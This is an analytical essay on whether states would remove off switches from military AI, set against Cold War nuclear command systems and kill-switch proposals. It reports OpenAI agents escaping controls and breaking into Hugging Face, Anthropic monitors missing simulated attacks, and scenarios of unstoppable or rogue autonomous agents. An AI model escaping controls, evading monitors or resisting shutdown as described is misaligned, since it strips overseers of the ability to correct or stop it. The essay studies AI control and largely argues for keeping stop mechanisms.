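Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that switching AI off becomes more damaging as people come to depend on it. Suppose an AI system schedules a country's trains, hospital supplies and ammunition deliveries, and the people who used to do this have moved to other jobs. The off switch still works, but a minister would hardly dare to use it. A commitment device only has to make going back damaging, so dependence can have the same effect, even if nobody arranged it to deter a rival. In much the same way, launch on warning may have become harder for an American president to refuse as training and target lists built up around it.

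An AI system may also resist being stopped. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that a company can turn off individual servers, but a powerful system runs on many of them and has no single off switch. Researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them, and even noticing the problem is difficult. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitors missed 20 attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten.

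A state that has lost control of a system has not committed itself to anything. To deter a rival, a state must be able to promise that nothing will happen if the rival complies. It cannot promise that for a system it does not control, so the rival may be frightened but has little reason to comply.

### The Pentagon and a supplier's off switch

The clearest official American statements of 2026 on who may stop a military AI system came out of a dispute between the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic. Anthropic's contracts prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In February Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, demanded that the company allow all lawful uses of Claude. It refused, and in March he declared its products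 a supply chain risk.

The Pentagon told a court that Anthropic "could attempt to disable its technology" during a military operation if it felt that its red lines were being crossed, and called this an unacceptable risk (Engadget, *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*). Anthropic answered in an April filing that it had no "kill switch" and could not see what its models were doing once the Pentagon had deployed them (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026). In September an appeals court ruled by two votes to one that the government could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The majority said the department "reasonably feared" that the company might alter Claude's design to stop it performing some tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). A few weeks earlier, a judge in California had ruled against the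 Pentagon over a parallel designation.

The Pentagon wanted to be sure that nobody else could stop its systems. That gave it more control over them, whereas a commitment device would have reduced its control. Still, a government that removes every outside veto leaves fewer people who could stop a mistake, even if it isn't trying to deter anyone.

President Trump has said on this subject that "we always have something to stop them". A leader who wanted rivals to believe he had given up the ability to switch AI systems off would be unlikely to say that. Since the break-in, OpenAI has also moved toward making its systems easier to stop. When its monitoring raises an alarm about an agent, staff must pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The timer version of Perimeter that the Soviets considered had the opposite default, since its rockets would have launched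 unless a leader intervened.

These statements concern ordinary control over AI. A state in conflict with a rival might still want a system it could not stop, and it could gain from one in at least four situations.

### Automatic cyber counter-attack

In August 2014 the magazine *Wired* published an interview with Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had leaked secrets of the National Security Agency (NSA). He described an American programme called MonsterMind, which would watch internet traffic for the start of a foreign attack, block it automatically, and could also launch a counterattack without a human decision.

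News reports differed on whether the programme existed yet. Zetter (2014), also writing for *Wired*, said the NSA was still developing it and that few details were available. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* called it a plan, while The Daily Beast's *NSA Bot Can Start Cyberwar Automatically* (2014) treated it as something the agency already had. All three relied on Snowden's account, so none independently confirms the others.

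More is public about a system called IKE, which NSA and US Cyber Command staff use in a joint operations centre. The Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, reported that IKE tracks every keystroke of 200 people, predicts whether a mission will succeed and can automatically run programs in sequence. So the United States has automated much of the work around its cyber operators, but this is not evidence that it lets a computer start a counter-attack by itself.

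An automatic counter-attack would be faster than one ordered by an official, who may not hear of a cyber attack until it is over. It might also be a more credible threat, because attackers know that an official who has to decide whether to hit back may prefer to let a small attack pass.

But an agency can switch off software that runs on its own computers, so an automatic counter-attack is reversible unless the agency goes to great trouble to make it irreversible. The NSA also kept MonsterMind secret. Duck of Minerva's *Monstermind or the Doomsday Machine?* (2014) compared it to the device in *Dr. Strangelove* and called it completely credible "now that we know about it". That goes too far, because Snowden had revealed at most that the program existed, not that the NSA was unable to turn it off.

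The trigger is the weakest part of automatic cyber retaliation, because an attacker can route an attack through computers in another country. A missile's path, by contrast, shows roughly where it came from. Snowden gave the example of someone in China making an attack look Russian, so that the United States ends up "shooting back at a Russian hospital".

Invented numbers can show how quickly such mistakes could add up. Suppose a country suffers 100 serious cyber attacks a year. If software counter-attacks automatically, the number falls to 60. If an officer has to approve each counter-attack, retaliation is a little less certain, so the number falls only to 70. The software blames the wrong country 5% of the time, and the officer catches four out of five of these mistakes. Each counter-attack on an innocent country has a 2% chance of starting a serious conflict.

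| | Automatic | Officer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks suffered each year | 60 | 70 |
| Counter-attacks on the wrong country each year | 3 | 0.7 |
| Chance of a serious conflict in one year | 5.9% | 1.4% |
| Chance of a serious conflict in ten years | 45% | 13% |

Automation prevents ten more attacks a year but raises the yearly chance of a serious conflict by 4.5 percentage points, so it would be worth having only if such a conflict did less harm than about 220 ordinary attacks.

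The 5% error rate also applies only if nobody is trying to cause errors, and some governments might want two others to fight. If a third country staged 20 attacks a year and fooled the software with half of them, it would add ten misdirected counter-attacks, and the yearly chance of a serious conflict would rise to about 23%.

Automation may not even deter very well. Suppose an attacker gains 10 from a successful attack and loses 15 if a counter-attack hits him. He will attack if he thinks the chance of being hit is below 67%. If he can shift the blame to someone else half the time, even a perfectly automatic system will hit him only half the time, so he still expects to gain 2.5. Nuclear threats are hard to believe because the victim may not want to retaliate. The victim of a cyberattack may be willing to retaliate but not know whom to hit, and automating the response does not remove that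 uncertainty.

Blocking attacks works better in this example. If the victim's defences stop 80% of attacks, the attacker's average gain before any retaliation is only 2, and a 13% chance of being hit is enough to deter him. He would face a 15% chance if investigators identified him half the time and the government hit back in 30% of those cases. Duck of Minerva made the related point that if MonsterMind could already stop an incoming attack, there was no good reason for it to strike back without a human's approval.

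Cyber weapons that move into enemy networks may be more dangerous than those that stay on their owner's systems. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) is about fully autonomous agents that plan and carry out cyber operations. It treats their development as inevitable and recommends research now into ways of disabling one that goes rogue. An agency that sends such an agent into enemy networks has a practical reason to leave it without any channel for recall, because the enemy could use that channel to find the agent or take it over. The agency would then give up the power to recall the weapon for the sake of stealth rather than deterrence, and, as with Perimeter, the enemy would not know that it had done so.

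### Hardening a project against sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* is mainly about stopping other countries' AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's project before it could produce superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The sabotage could begin covertly, go on to open cyber attacks and, as a last resort, include bombing the data centres. If every state expects this, each has less reason to race ahead. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

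In such a world the off switch is an obvious target. A spy who steals the emergency shutdown codes can stop the project without damaging anything. The owner could protect the switch better, or could decide that it is safer not to have one. It might then remove remote shutdown, spread copies of the system over many sites and have each copy restart the others.

The state would gain a project that survives sabotage, much as Perimeter's hardened silos helped the launch order survive an attack, and credibility would be a by-product. The state would want its rival to know that sabotage was hopeless but not how the defences worked, a difficulty Moscow also had with Perimeter. Unlike a launch system, which does nothing until somebody attacks, the AI system would keep running whether or not the rival had done anything wrong.

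*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyber attack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. This is the objection that should worry a government most. Suppose hardening a project cuts the chance that malware delays it from 70% to 5%, but creates a 20% chance that the rival bombs the data centre instead. The owner has then avoided a probable delay by accepting a risk of war.

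Hendrycks and colleagues agree that hardening is costly and destabilising. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, argues that capable states would threaten sabotage in any case, and that the right measures could turn this impulse into stable deterrence. If so, states would have a reason to leave their projects vulnerable to a rival's sabotage. They would also have a reason to keep an off switch, because an owner who cannot stop a project cannot give in when a rival threatens to bomb it.

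AI companies and governments try to keep intruders out of data centres, but there is no public evidence that any state has given up its own ability to switch off its AI systems for this purpose.

### Showing that one cannot pause

A state may want to be unable to give in. If rivals are pressing it to pause a dangerous AI project, it could show them that it can't, and they might stop asking. This is the tactic of Schelling's driver without brakes, and it has the same weakness, which is that if both sides use it, neither can stop.

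Suppose two states would each gain 5 if both paused. If only one pauses, it loses 2 and the other gains 10. If neither pauses, each loses 20 in an accident. A state that has visibly given up the ability to pause can expect to gain 10, because its rival would rather lose 2 than 20. If neither has given it up, assume that they agree to pause together. Giving it up is then the better choice as long as the chance that the rival is doing the same is below 5 in 23, or about 22%. If each state gave it up with that probability, both would do so in about one case in 21, and neither could undo it.

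Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) mention this danger in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, calling it a "commitment race". Whoever commits first gains the advantage, so each side is under pressure to commit before it has thought things through. The danger exists even if neither side is greedy. One state might build a system that punishes anyone who demands more than half of the world's computing power, while a more populous state builds one that will not accept less than two-thirds. Each may consider its own rule fair, and they discover that the rules conflict only when it is too late to change either.

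The race depends on the rival giving way, and the rival could sometimes refuse. If it refused to pause in one case out of six, a committed state would gain only 5 on average, no more than if both paused. If the rival refused slightly more often, committing would not be worthwhile. But each refusal would leave the rival 18 worse off than giving way, so its threat to refuse is hard to believe. It might need its own commitment device to make the threat credible.

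A state can convincingly show that it cannot stop an AI model by publishing the model's weights, the numbers that define a trained system. Once thousands of people have downloaded them, no government can get them back, and anyone can verify this. Publication is more clearly irreversible than anything the Americans or Soviets built into their launch systems. But it also gives the model to the rival, and the state could still pause work on the next one. A law against pausing would give less away to the rival, but the legislature could repeal it.

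A government also needs the ability to pause for its own sake. The most likely reason to stop a dangerous project is that its own engineers have found something alarming, and a state that had given up the power to stop would have to carry on regardless. The leaders Reiter describes would presumably dread this as much as fighting the wrong war. No state has publicly shown that it is unable to pause. A government that says it cannot pause because a rival would overtake it is stating a preference, which a good enough offer could change.

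### Acting for dead leaders

A state that fears decapitation could set up an AI system to take over some of its leaders' work if they die or lose contact. The system might direct air defences, move troops, restart the power grid or retaliate. An enemy would then gain less by killing the leaders. The system might also make the leaders calmer in a crisis, as Yarynich said Perimeter was meant to do for Soviet leaders.

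The leaders could switch the system off while they were alive and in contact. After their deaths, only someone with the right codes could do so, and there might be no such person. If only the president and the defence minister could authorise a shutdown, an agriculture minister who succeeded them might be unable to stop the war, even if both he and the enemy wanted to negotiate.

The trigger would probably be less reliable than Perimeter's. Perimeter's conditions included nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, which are hard to mistake for anything else. A system meant to take over after a conventional or cyber attack would have to rely on weaker evidence, mainly that the leaders were not answering, which could also happen because of a broken cable.

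States already have human ways to prepare for decapitation, such as lines of succession, predelegation and the letters on British submarines. A person who takes over can decide that the dead leaders' instructions no longer make sense. A state would be most tempted to use AI instead if it did not trust its officers or expected to lose most of them at once. Horowitz writes that new technologies often go through a "hype period", when people overestimate them and are less likely to look for errors. A government that felt vulnerable during that period could buy a system that was not ready.

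Perimeter remains the closest known case, and it most likely had officers in the bunker. A retired Russian general described an automatic mode for the upgraded bunker, which would be a closer case. But that mode would need only a few sensors and a fixed rule, and his statement doesn't imply that it uses AI.

### The Dead Hand comparison

Hammond and colleagues use Perimeter, the Soviet system "often called 'Dead Hand'", as a case study of what could go wrong when AI makes commitments. They describe it as an automated system that guaranteed a nuclear launch if the leaders were incapacitated. They say it was meant as a deterrent and made retaliation a credible commitment, but its "automatic and largely irrevocable nature" left little chance to override it once triggered.

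Much of Hammond and colleagues' account does not fit the evidence. Perimeter was secret, so it could not have made a threat credible in Washington, and Hoffman, whose book they cite, says that the Soviets dropped the fully automatic version. They are right about the last stage, because there was no known way to stop the silo missiles once the command rockets were transmitting.

Their other example is from the 2003 Iraq war, when an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system and chose to trust it. They had a working off switch and did not use it, which suggests that a state can lose much of the benefit of an off switch without removing it. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that having a human in the loop does not guarantee control.

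Their general argument does not depend on either example. They point out that a commitment made through an AI agent may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand more decisions to AI. This describes the incentive fairly, but Reiter would reply that governments have had it for decades and have so far resisted it.

They also suggest that AI could allow commitments that older machines could not. Lawyers and economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't specify what should happen in every situation, and no contract can. A simple trigger, like the five explosions that set off Kahn's doomsday machine, has the same problem, while an AI system might weigh the evidence and respond only to the act its owner wanted to deter. Hammond and colleagues also see a danger here, since a state could use AI-controlled weapons to enforce demands too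 complicated for a tripwire to cover.

### What the owner would be binding itself to

A nuclear threat commits a state to a fixed response to one event, and both its leaders and the enemy know what that response is when the threat is made. An AI system that runs a cyber campaign or a country's defences acts all the time, and its owner cannot list in advance everything it will do. Hendrycks and colleagues describe AI systems as "grown" and not designed. Engineers train them and then test them to find out how they behave, but the tests do not cover every situation. A state that removed the off switch would commit itself to whatever the system did, including actions the state had never chosen.

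Even a very reliable AI system would have many opportunities to go wrong. If it made 1,000 important decisions a day, and its owner would have wanted to stop only one in a million, the chance of at least one such decision would be about 31% in a year and 97% in ten years. Perimeter's crew would have had a single decision to make, and only after a nuclear attack.

Two such systems could also trigger each other. In the American stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, about $1 trillion of value disappeared in 15 minutes while trading programs reacted to one another faster than people could follow. Later studies found that the programs made the crash worse but did not cause it. A temporary halt in trading, the market's off switch, helped contain the damage for everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues want humans to act as a similar backstop against a "flash war", but humans could not stop the fighting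 this way if both sides had removed their off switches to look resolute.

Unpredictability also weakens the threat. A rival gives way because it expects that doing so will keep it safe, so it has less reason to give way if the system might attack anyway. The judgement that would let an AI system tell an accident from an attack makes the system harder to predict. A rival can read a fixed rule, such as one triggered by five explosions, and know how to avoid setting it off, but it cannot do this with a system that sometimes surprises its own makers.

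AI systems also become outdated quickly. The Soviets could leave command rockets in their silos for years, because a rocket that could transmit an order in 1985 could still do so in 1990. An AI system that nobody had updated for five years would probably lose easily to a rival's newer ones, so its owner would want to keep repairing and retraining it. But anyone who can install a new version can also install one that does nothing, so a state that kept updating its system would still be able to switch it off. To give up that power, the state would have to stop the updates, and its deterrent would then grow weaker every year.

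## Can a state protect its off switch from an enemy without giving it up?

An enemy that gains control of a state's off switch can disarm the state without firing a shot. This is one reason a state might consider removing the switch, though it could try to protect the switch instead. Nuclear-armed states have faced a similar problem since the 1950s, because they want their weapons always to work when a leader gives the order and never to work otherwise. Feaver and Geers call this the always/never dilemma in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, since measures that help with one aim can hurt the other. For example, a lock that keeps a deranged officer from firing a missile will also stop a loyal officer who has a valid order but never received the code.

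The same dilemma applies to an off switch, which should always work for its owner and never for an enemy. Letting more people and places send a stop order makes the switch more reliable for the owner, but it also gives an enemy more people to bribe and more places to break into.

### Coded locks

In 1962 the United States had nuclear weapons at bases across Europe, some of them on allied aircraft and missiles. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for all the weapons assigned to NATO commands. These locks keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code, so the people who have the weapon cannot use it unless a higher headquarters sends them the code.

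Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, wrote the attached memo. He thought the available locks would probably stop a lone psychotic and would deter troops from firing without permission in a crisis. They would not fully protect a weapon seized by a foreign power, because that required a weapon that could destroy itself if someone tampered with it. Wiesner accepted that a weapon would be useless if the number that unlocked it never arrived. In an emergency, he wrote, commanders could release the number to the American officer guarding the weapon. This would make the weapon as ready to fire as it was before the lock was added, but would remove the protection.

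The Air Force seems to have gone further with the Minuteman missiles at home. According to Blair (2015), the code that unlocked them was 00000000 until 1977, and every crew knew it. The Air Force told Congress that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman. Blair's evidence is better than this denial: a 1973 manual told crews to keep the code switches at eight zeros under normal conditions, and the launch checklist had no step for entering another code. Strategic Air Command's own history for 1977 also describes removing the unlock code from the launch centres, so the centres must have held it before.

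Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, attributes much of the resistance to locks to generals who disliked Kennedy and took his order as a sign that he distrusted them. He credits the change to Blair, who told Congress about the zeros. According to the Air Force history that Blair quotes, however, Strategic Air Command needed a real lock because it wanted to let one crew member sleep on duty, which meant relaxing the rule that two people must watch each other. From then on, crews received the unlock code as part of the launch order, so an enemy who blocked the order would also keep the missiles locked.

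### Authority given in advance

Predelegation avoids that problem by letting commanders act when nobody can reach the president. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes how President Eisenhower repeatedly tightened the wording of his instructions so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". Only six or seven top commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to no one. The authority lasted only until a commander could contact the president or a successor.

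The instructions were still broad, covering a major assault on large American forces abroad and generally not distinguishing between nuclear and conventional attacks. If the Warsaw Pact had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. But some orders could still have been reversed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* told the Atlantic commander to warn the crews of manned forces that they might be recalled before they reached their targets.

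Predelegation clashes with coded locks. Feaver and Geers point out that a commander who must be able to act after Washington is destroyed needs everything required to give a valid launch order. He could therefore give an unauthorised order that his subordinates could not tell from a real one. Some commanders had strong views on when to strike. General Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission in 1957 that he would destroy the Russians' planes on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack.

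Instructions can also become unsuitable. By 1968 the plan for what to do if the president was dead or missing included "a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China", and President Johnson's advisers recommended allowing a response against only one of them. Under the old plan, a commander following orders might have destroyed a country that had done nothing.

### A letter in a safe

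British submarines have no permissive action links. Gower (2019), in *United Kingdom*, explains that this follows from the letters of last resort, the prime minister's handwritten orders to submarine commanders. Gower, a retired rear admiral formerly responsible for nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, infers that each submarine sails with everything it needs to launch. In normal circumstances, two officers other than the captain must authenticate a firing order. This protects against one rogue officer but would not stop a crew that agreed to launch.

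The letter's contents remain secret. Forces News lists four possible instructions: retaliate, don't retaliate, use your own judgement, or put the submarine under American or Australian command. The list may be only tradition. In 2026 the Ministry of Defence said in response to a freedom of information request that it held no information on the options (tompashby, *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains*).

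Gower argues that the letters deter whatever orders they contain, because an enemy cannot rule out an order to retaliate. The invented attacker in the first section strikes in peacetime only if he puts the chance of retaliation below about 9%, so a one-in-five chance would deter him. It would not deter him in that section's crisis, where his threshold is about 55%. In peacetime, at least, a prime minister can therefore write "don't retaliate" and still deter an attack, as long as nobody finds out. This is nearly the opposite of Schelling's advice, because the threat works without the leader giving up the power to decline to retaliate.

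After death, the prime minister can no longer change the order. A commander at sea also has to work out whether Britain still exists, and he can listen for broadcasts but cannot radio home to ask. The historian Peter Hennessy raised this difficulty in a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2007). Gower says that the commander must complete a long and complicated process before opening the letter. If an enemy can't find the submarine, the commander has the time for this that a Minuteman crew expecting warheads in ten minutes lacks.

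### Destroying a missile in flight

Engineers have long known how to stop a missile after launch. A test missile carries explosives that a safety officer can set off by radio if it goes off course. Strategic Air Command refused to put them on operational missiles because the Soviets might learn to detonate the whole force in flight, according to the writer Eric Schlosser (quoted in Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*). General Thomas Power, who succeeded LeMay, also objected that someone with inside knowledge could "dud" the weapons.

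The physicist Frankel tried to answer this question in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990). Frankel noted that the United States and the Soviet Union had each promised in 1971 to make every effort to destroy or disarm a weapon launched by accident. Nearly 20 years later, the United States still had no way to do so.

In Frankel's design, each missile would hold a random number and destroy itself on receiving the same number by satellite. A 32-digit binary number has about 4.3 billion possible values. If the missile accepted only 100 attempts, an enemy who guessed would have about one chance in 43 million. Theft of the numbers is a more serious danger, so Frankel proposed changing them regularly, storing them in separate groups and splitting each one between several centres. An enemy would then have to break into many places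 to disarm much of the force.

McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, told Frankel that a president would want to hear that there was "no risk". Frankel therefore added a "disable code", which leaders could send once they had irreversibly decided to attack. It would permanently turn off the destruct mechanism, making a stolen destruct code useless. In peacetime and in a crisis, when an accident was more likely than a deliberate war, the owner could still stop the missiles.

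This Cold War proposal protects the switch from the enemy for as long as the owner might need it and removes it only at the end. Frankel suggested that senior leaders keep the disable codes even if lower commanders received authority to launch. But after a decapitation attack there might be nobody to send them, and an enemy with stolen destruct codes could stop the retaliation.

Frankel also thought his system would make launch on warning more credible. A president might be more willing to launch if he had about 20 minutes of flight time to find out whether the alarm was real. But a rival may expect a president who can destroy his own missiles in flight to lose his nerve and do so. Which effect is larger depends on the president. Suppose a president who could not undo a launch would fire on 10% of real warnings. If being able to undo it raised that to 50%, and he then lost his nerve after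 30% of those launches, his missiles would still arrive after 35% of real warnings.

The other side would see the missiles coming and might fire back before they blew up, or not believe they had been destroyed. Frankel proposed setting off each warhead in space with a very small nuclear explosion that the other side's satellites could detect. That might convince an enemy willing to wait, but a country with its own missiles ready to launch on warning might not wait.

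### Slowing the launch on purpose

De-alerting means making missiles physically unable to launch quickly, for example by storing their warheads separately. This prevents a launch on a false alarm, but it also prevents the owner from launching quickly on a real one. Most proposals have both sides do this openly, under inspection, while keeping a smaller force of about 500 warheads on alert.

Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, doubts that these proposals would help. He calculated that fewer Russian missiles would survive an American first strike if each side had 500 warheads on alert than with the larger forces of 2005. Russia would therefore have just as much reason to launch on warning. Helping Russia repair its early-warning system could also be dangerous, because officers who trust their equipment are more likely to believe a false alarm. Distrust can be useful,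 as Petrov's doubts about his new satellites were in 1983.

Open de-alerting could also start a race to rearm in a crisis. If one country starts putting warheads back on its missiles, the other will see it and may hurry to do the same. Whichever finishes first could briefly be able to strike a rival that cannot shoot back quickly.

Podvig's solution is to take all the missiles off alert secretly. This would prevent accidental launches just as well as doing it openly, and since an attacker could never tell when the missiles were off alert, he would have to assume that they were ready. Unlike a commitment device, which fails if the rival doesn't know about it, this arrangement depends on secrecy, because a spy who learned that the missiles were off alert this week would know when to attack.

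Britain already does something similar at sea. Its submarine missiles are normally at several days' notice to fire, and Gower writes that a prime minister can shorten this in secret without inflaming a crisis. Even if the secret got out, an enemy would still have to find the submarine. Secret de-alerting is therefore riskier for vulnerable silos, which most need it, than for a force that could survive an attack anyway.

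### Stop orders for AI

In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test, two members of the US House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Ted Lieu's office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* describes a series of steps, starting with slowing a model's output. British MPs have proposed a last-resort power to shut down data centres, which the government has not endorsed (A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*).

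A company that receives such an order needs to know that it is genuine. The owner can sign stop orders with a secret digital key, so that the system accepts only orders with a valid signature. The key serves the same purpose as Frankel's destruct code, and an enemy can steal the key. Axios reports that MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, already sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can block the credentials of a single AI agent or of an entire company account. The option to stop everything at once is useful in an emergency, but a saboteur would also want that option most.

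Splitting the key among several officials makes it harder to steal. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) recommends this for AI chips that run only with a valid licence, so that issuing a licence would require several independent parties to cooperate. Suppose the key authorises a stop order, and an enemy has a 5% chance of stealing any one official's share. Each official is unreachable 20% of the time in an ordinary emergency and 60% of the time after an attack on the capital. The table compares a single official with a rule that any three of five must agree.

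| | One official | Any three of five |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy can send a stop order | 5% | 0.1% |
| Owner cannot stop the system in an ordinary emergency | 20% | 6% |
| Owner cannot stop the system after an attack on the capital | 60% | 68% |

These invented numbers assume that thefts and absences are independent. On that assumption, splitting the key helps with both problems until the enemy attacks the leadership. After an attack, it makes the owner slightly less able to stop the system. The Cold War solution was to give authority to people outside the capital, but each of them would be another target for spies.

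An owner might also set different rules for short and long stops. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that any worried employee could trigger a first pause, with more senior approval needed for longer ones. This limits the harm from a mistaken pause and makes a dangerous delay in stopping unlikely. It suits a research project, where an hour's pause does little harm, better than an air-defence system, where one hostile employee could disable the defences for an hour as bombers arrived.

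### Dormant systems and expiring permission

A state can keep an AI system dormant until a crisis, as the Soviets did with Perimeter. A dormant system cannot start a war by mistake, but activating it may alarm a rival who notices, just as putting warheads back on missiles would. Software can start without visible preparation, so its activation may be easier to hide. A nervous government might also leave the system on for years.

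With expiring permission, the system stops unless the owner keeps renewing its licence, so the owner doesn't need to send a stop order. But an enemy could also stop it by cutting the communication line. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests licences that last for days, to allow time to restore contact or carry new ones in by hand. But if the system goes wrong just after a renewal, a seven-day licence lets it run for nearly a week. The owner would want a separate stop order for emergencies, with expiry as a backup in case the order failed. An enemy who destroyed every key used to issue licences would disable the chips permanently, so the owner would also need copies of the keys in several places.

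Licence expiry is a poor fit for retaliation because Perimeter and the letters of last resort are meant for when contact with the leaders is lost, which is when a licence would run out. Expiry also affects only chips that require a licence. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that shutting down an AI system is relatively straightforward while it remains in data centres, but that if it had spread beyond them, the authorities would first have to find the hardware.

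### Making it safe to stop

All these measures matter less if the state can manage without the system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that shutting down a system may require handing critical tasks, such as driving, to another system designed to reduce the risk. For a state, this could mean keeping an older air-defence program, or people who still know how to schedule trains. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly recommends deciding in advance who can authorise a shutdown and which functions must continue by independent means.

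A good fallback makes it safer for a state to keep its off switch, much as submarines make it safer for a nuclear state to wait before launching. An enemy who triggers the switch gains little, so the owner has less reason to remove it and can respond to a doubtful alarm by stopping the system and checking. But the fallback must be separate from that system. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that unplugging a whole data centre would also cut off any important non-AI computing there, so a fallback in the same building would shut down with the system it was supposed to replace. A fallback also costs money every year and may never be used, so a finance ministry could easily cut it.

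### When removing the switch adds nothing

In the first section's crisis, the enemy attacks if he puts the chance of retaliation below about 55%. Suppose an AI system with no off switch would retaliate successfully 90% of the time. If it has a switch that the enemy has a 2% chance of triggering, the chance of retaliation falls to 88%, which deters him just as well. The owner would gain nothing by removing the switch and would lose the ability to correct a mistake. If the enemy had a 50% chance of triggering it, the chance of retaliation would be 45% and he would attack. Removing the switch would then help, but so would splitting the key or adding a fallback, and both would leave the owner able to stop the system.

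Protecting the switch does not help if the rival doubts the leader's will to retaliate. If he thinks the leader would use the switch to stop retaliation half the time, he puts the chance of retaliation at 44% instead of 88%, and he attacks. No lock or code can change this, because he expects the leader, who has the right to stop the system, to do so. In principle, removing the switch would add most to deterrence in this case, if the leader could prove to the rival that it was gone. The leader could instead let someone else decide whether to retaliate, as Eisenhower and British prime ministers did, and that person could still refuse.

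Some governments may be unable to protect an off switch. If foreign spies have penetrated a government so thoroughly that it can't find five officials to trust with parts of a key, it has a real reason to want a system that nobody can stop. But the same spies could probably reach the engineers who build that system, and an engineer could leave a hidden off switch that only the enemy knew about.
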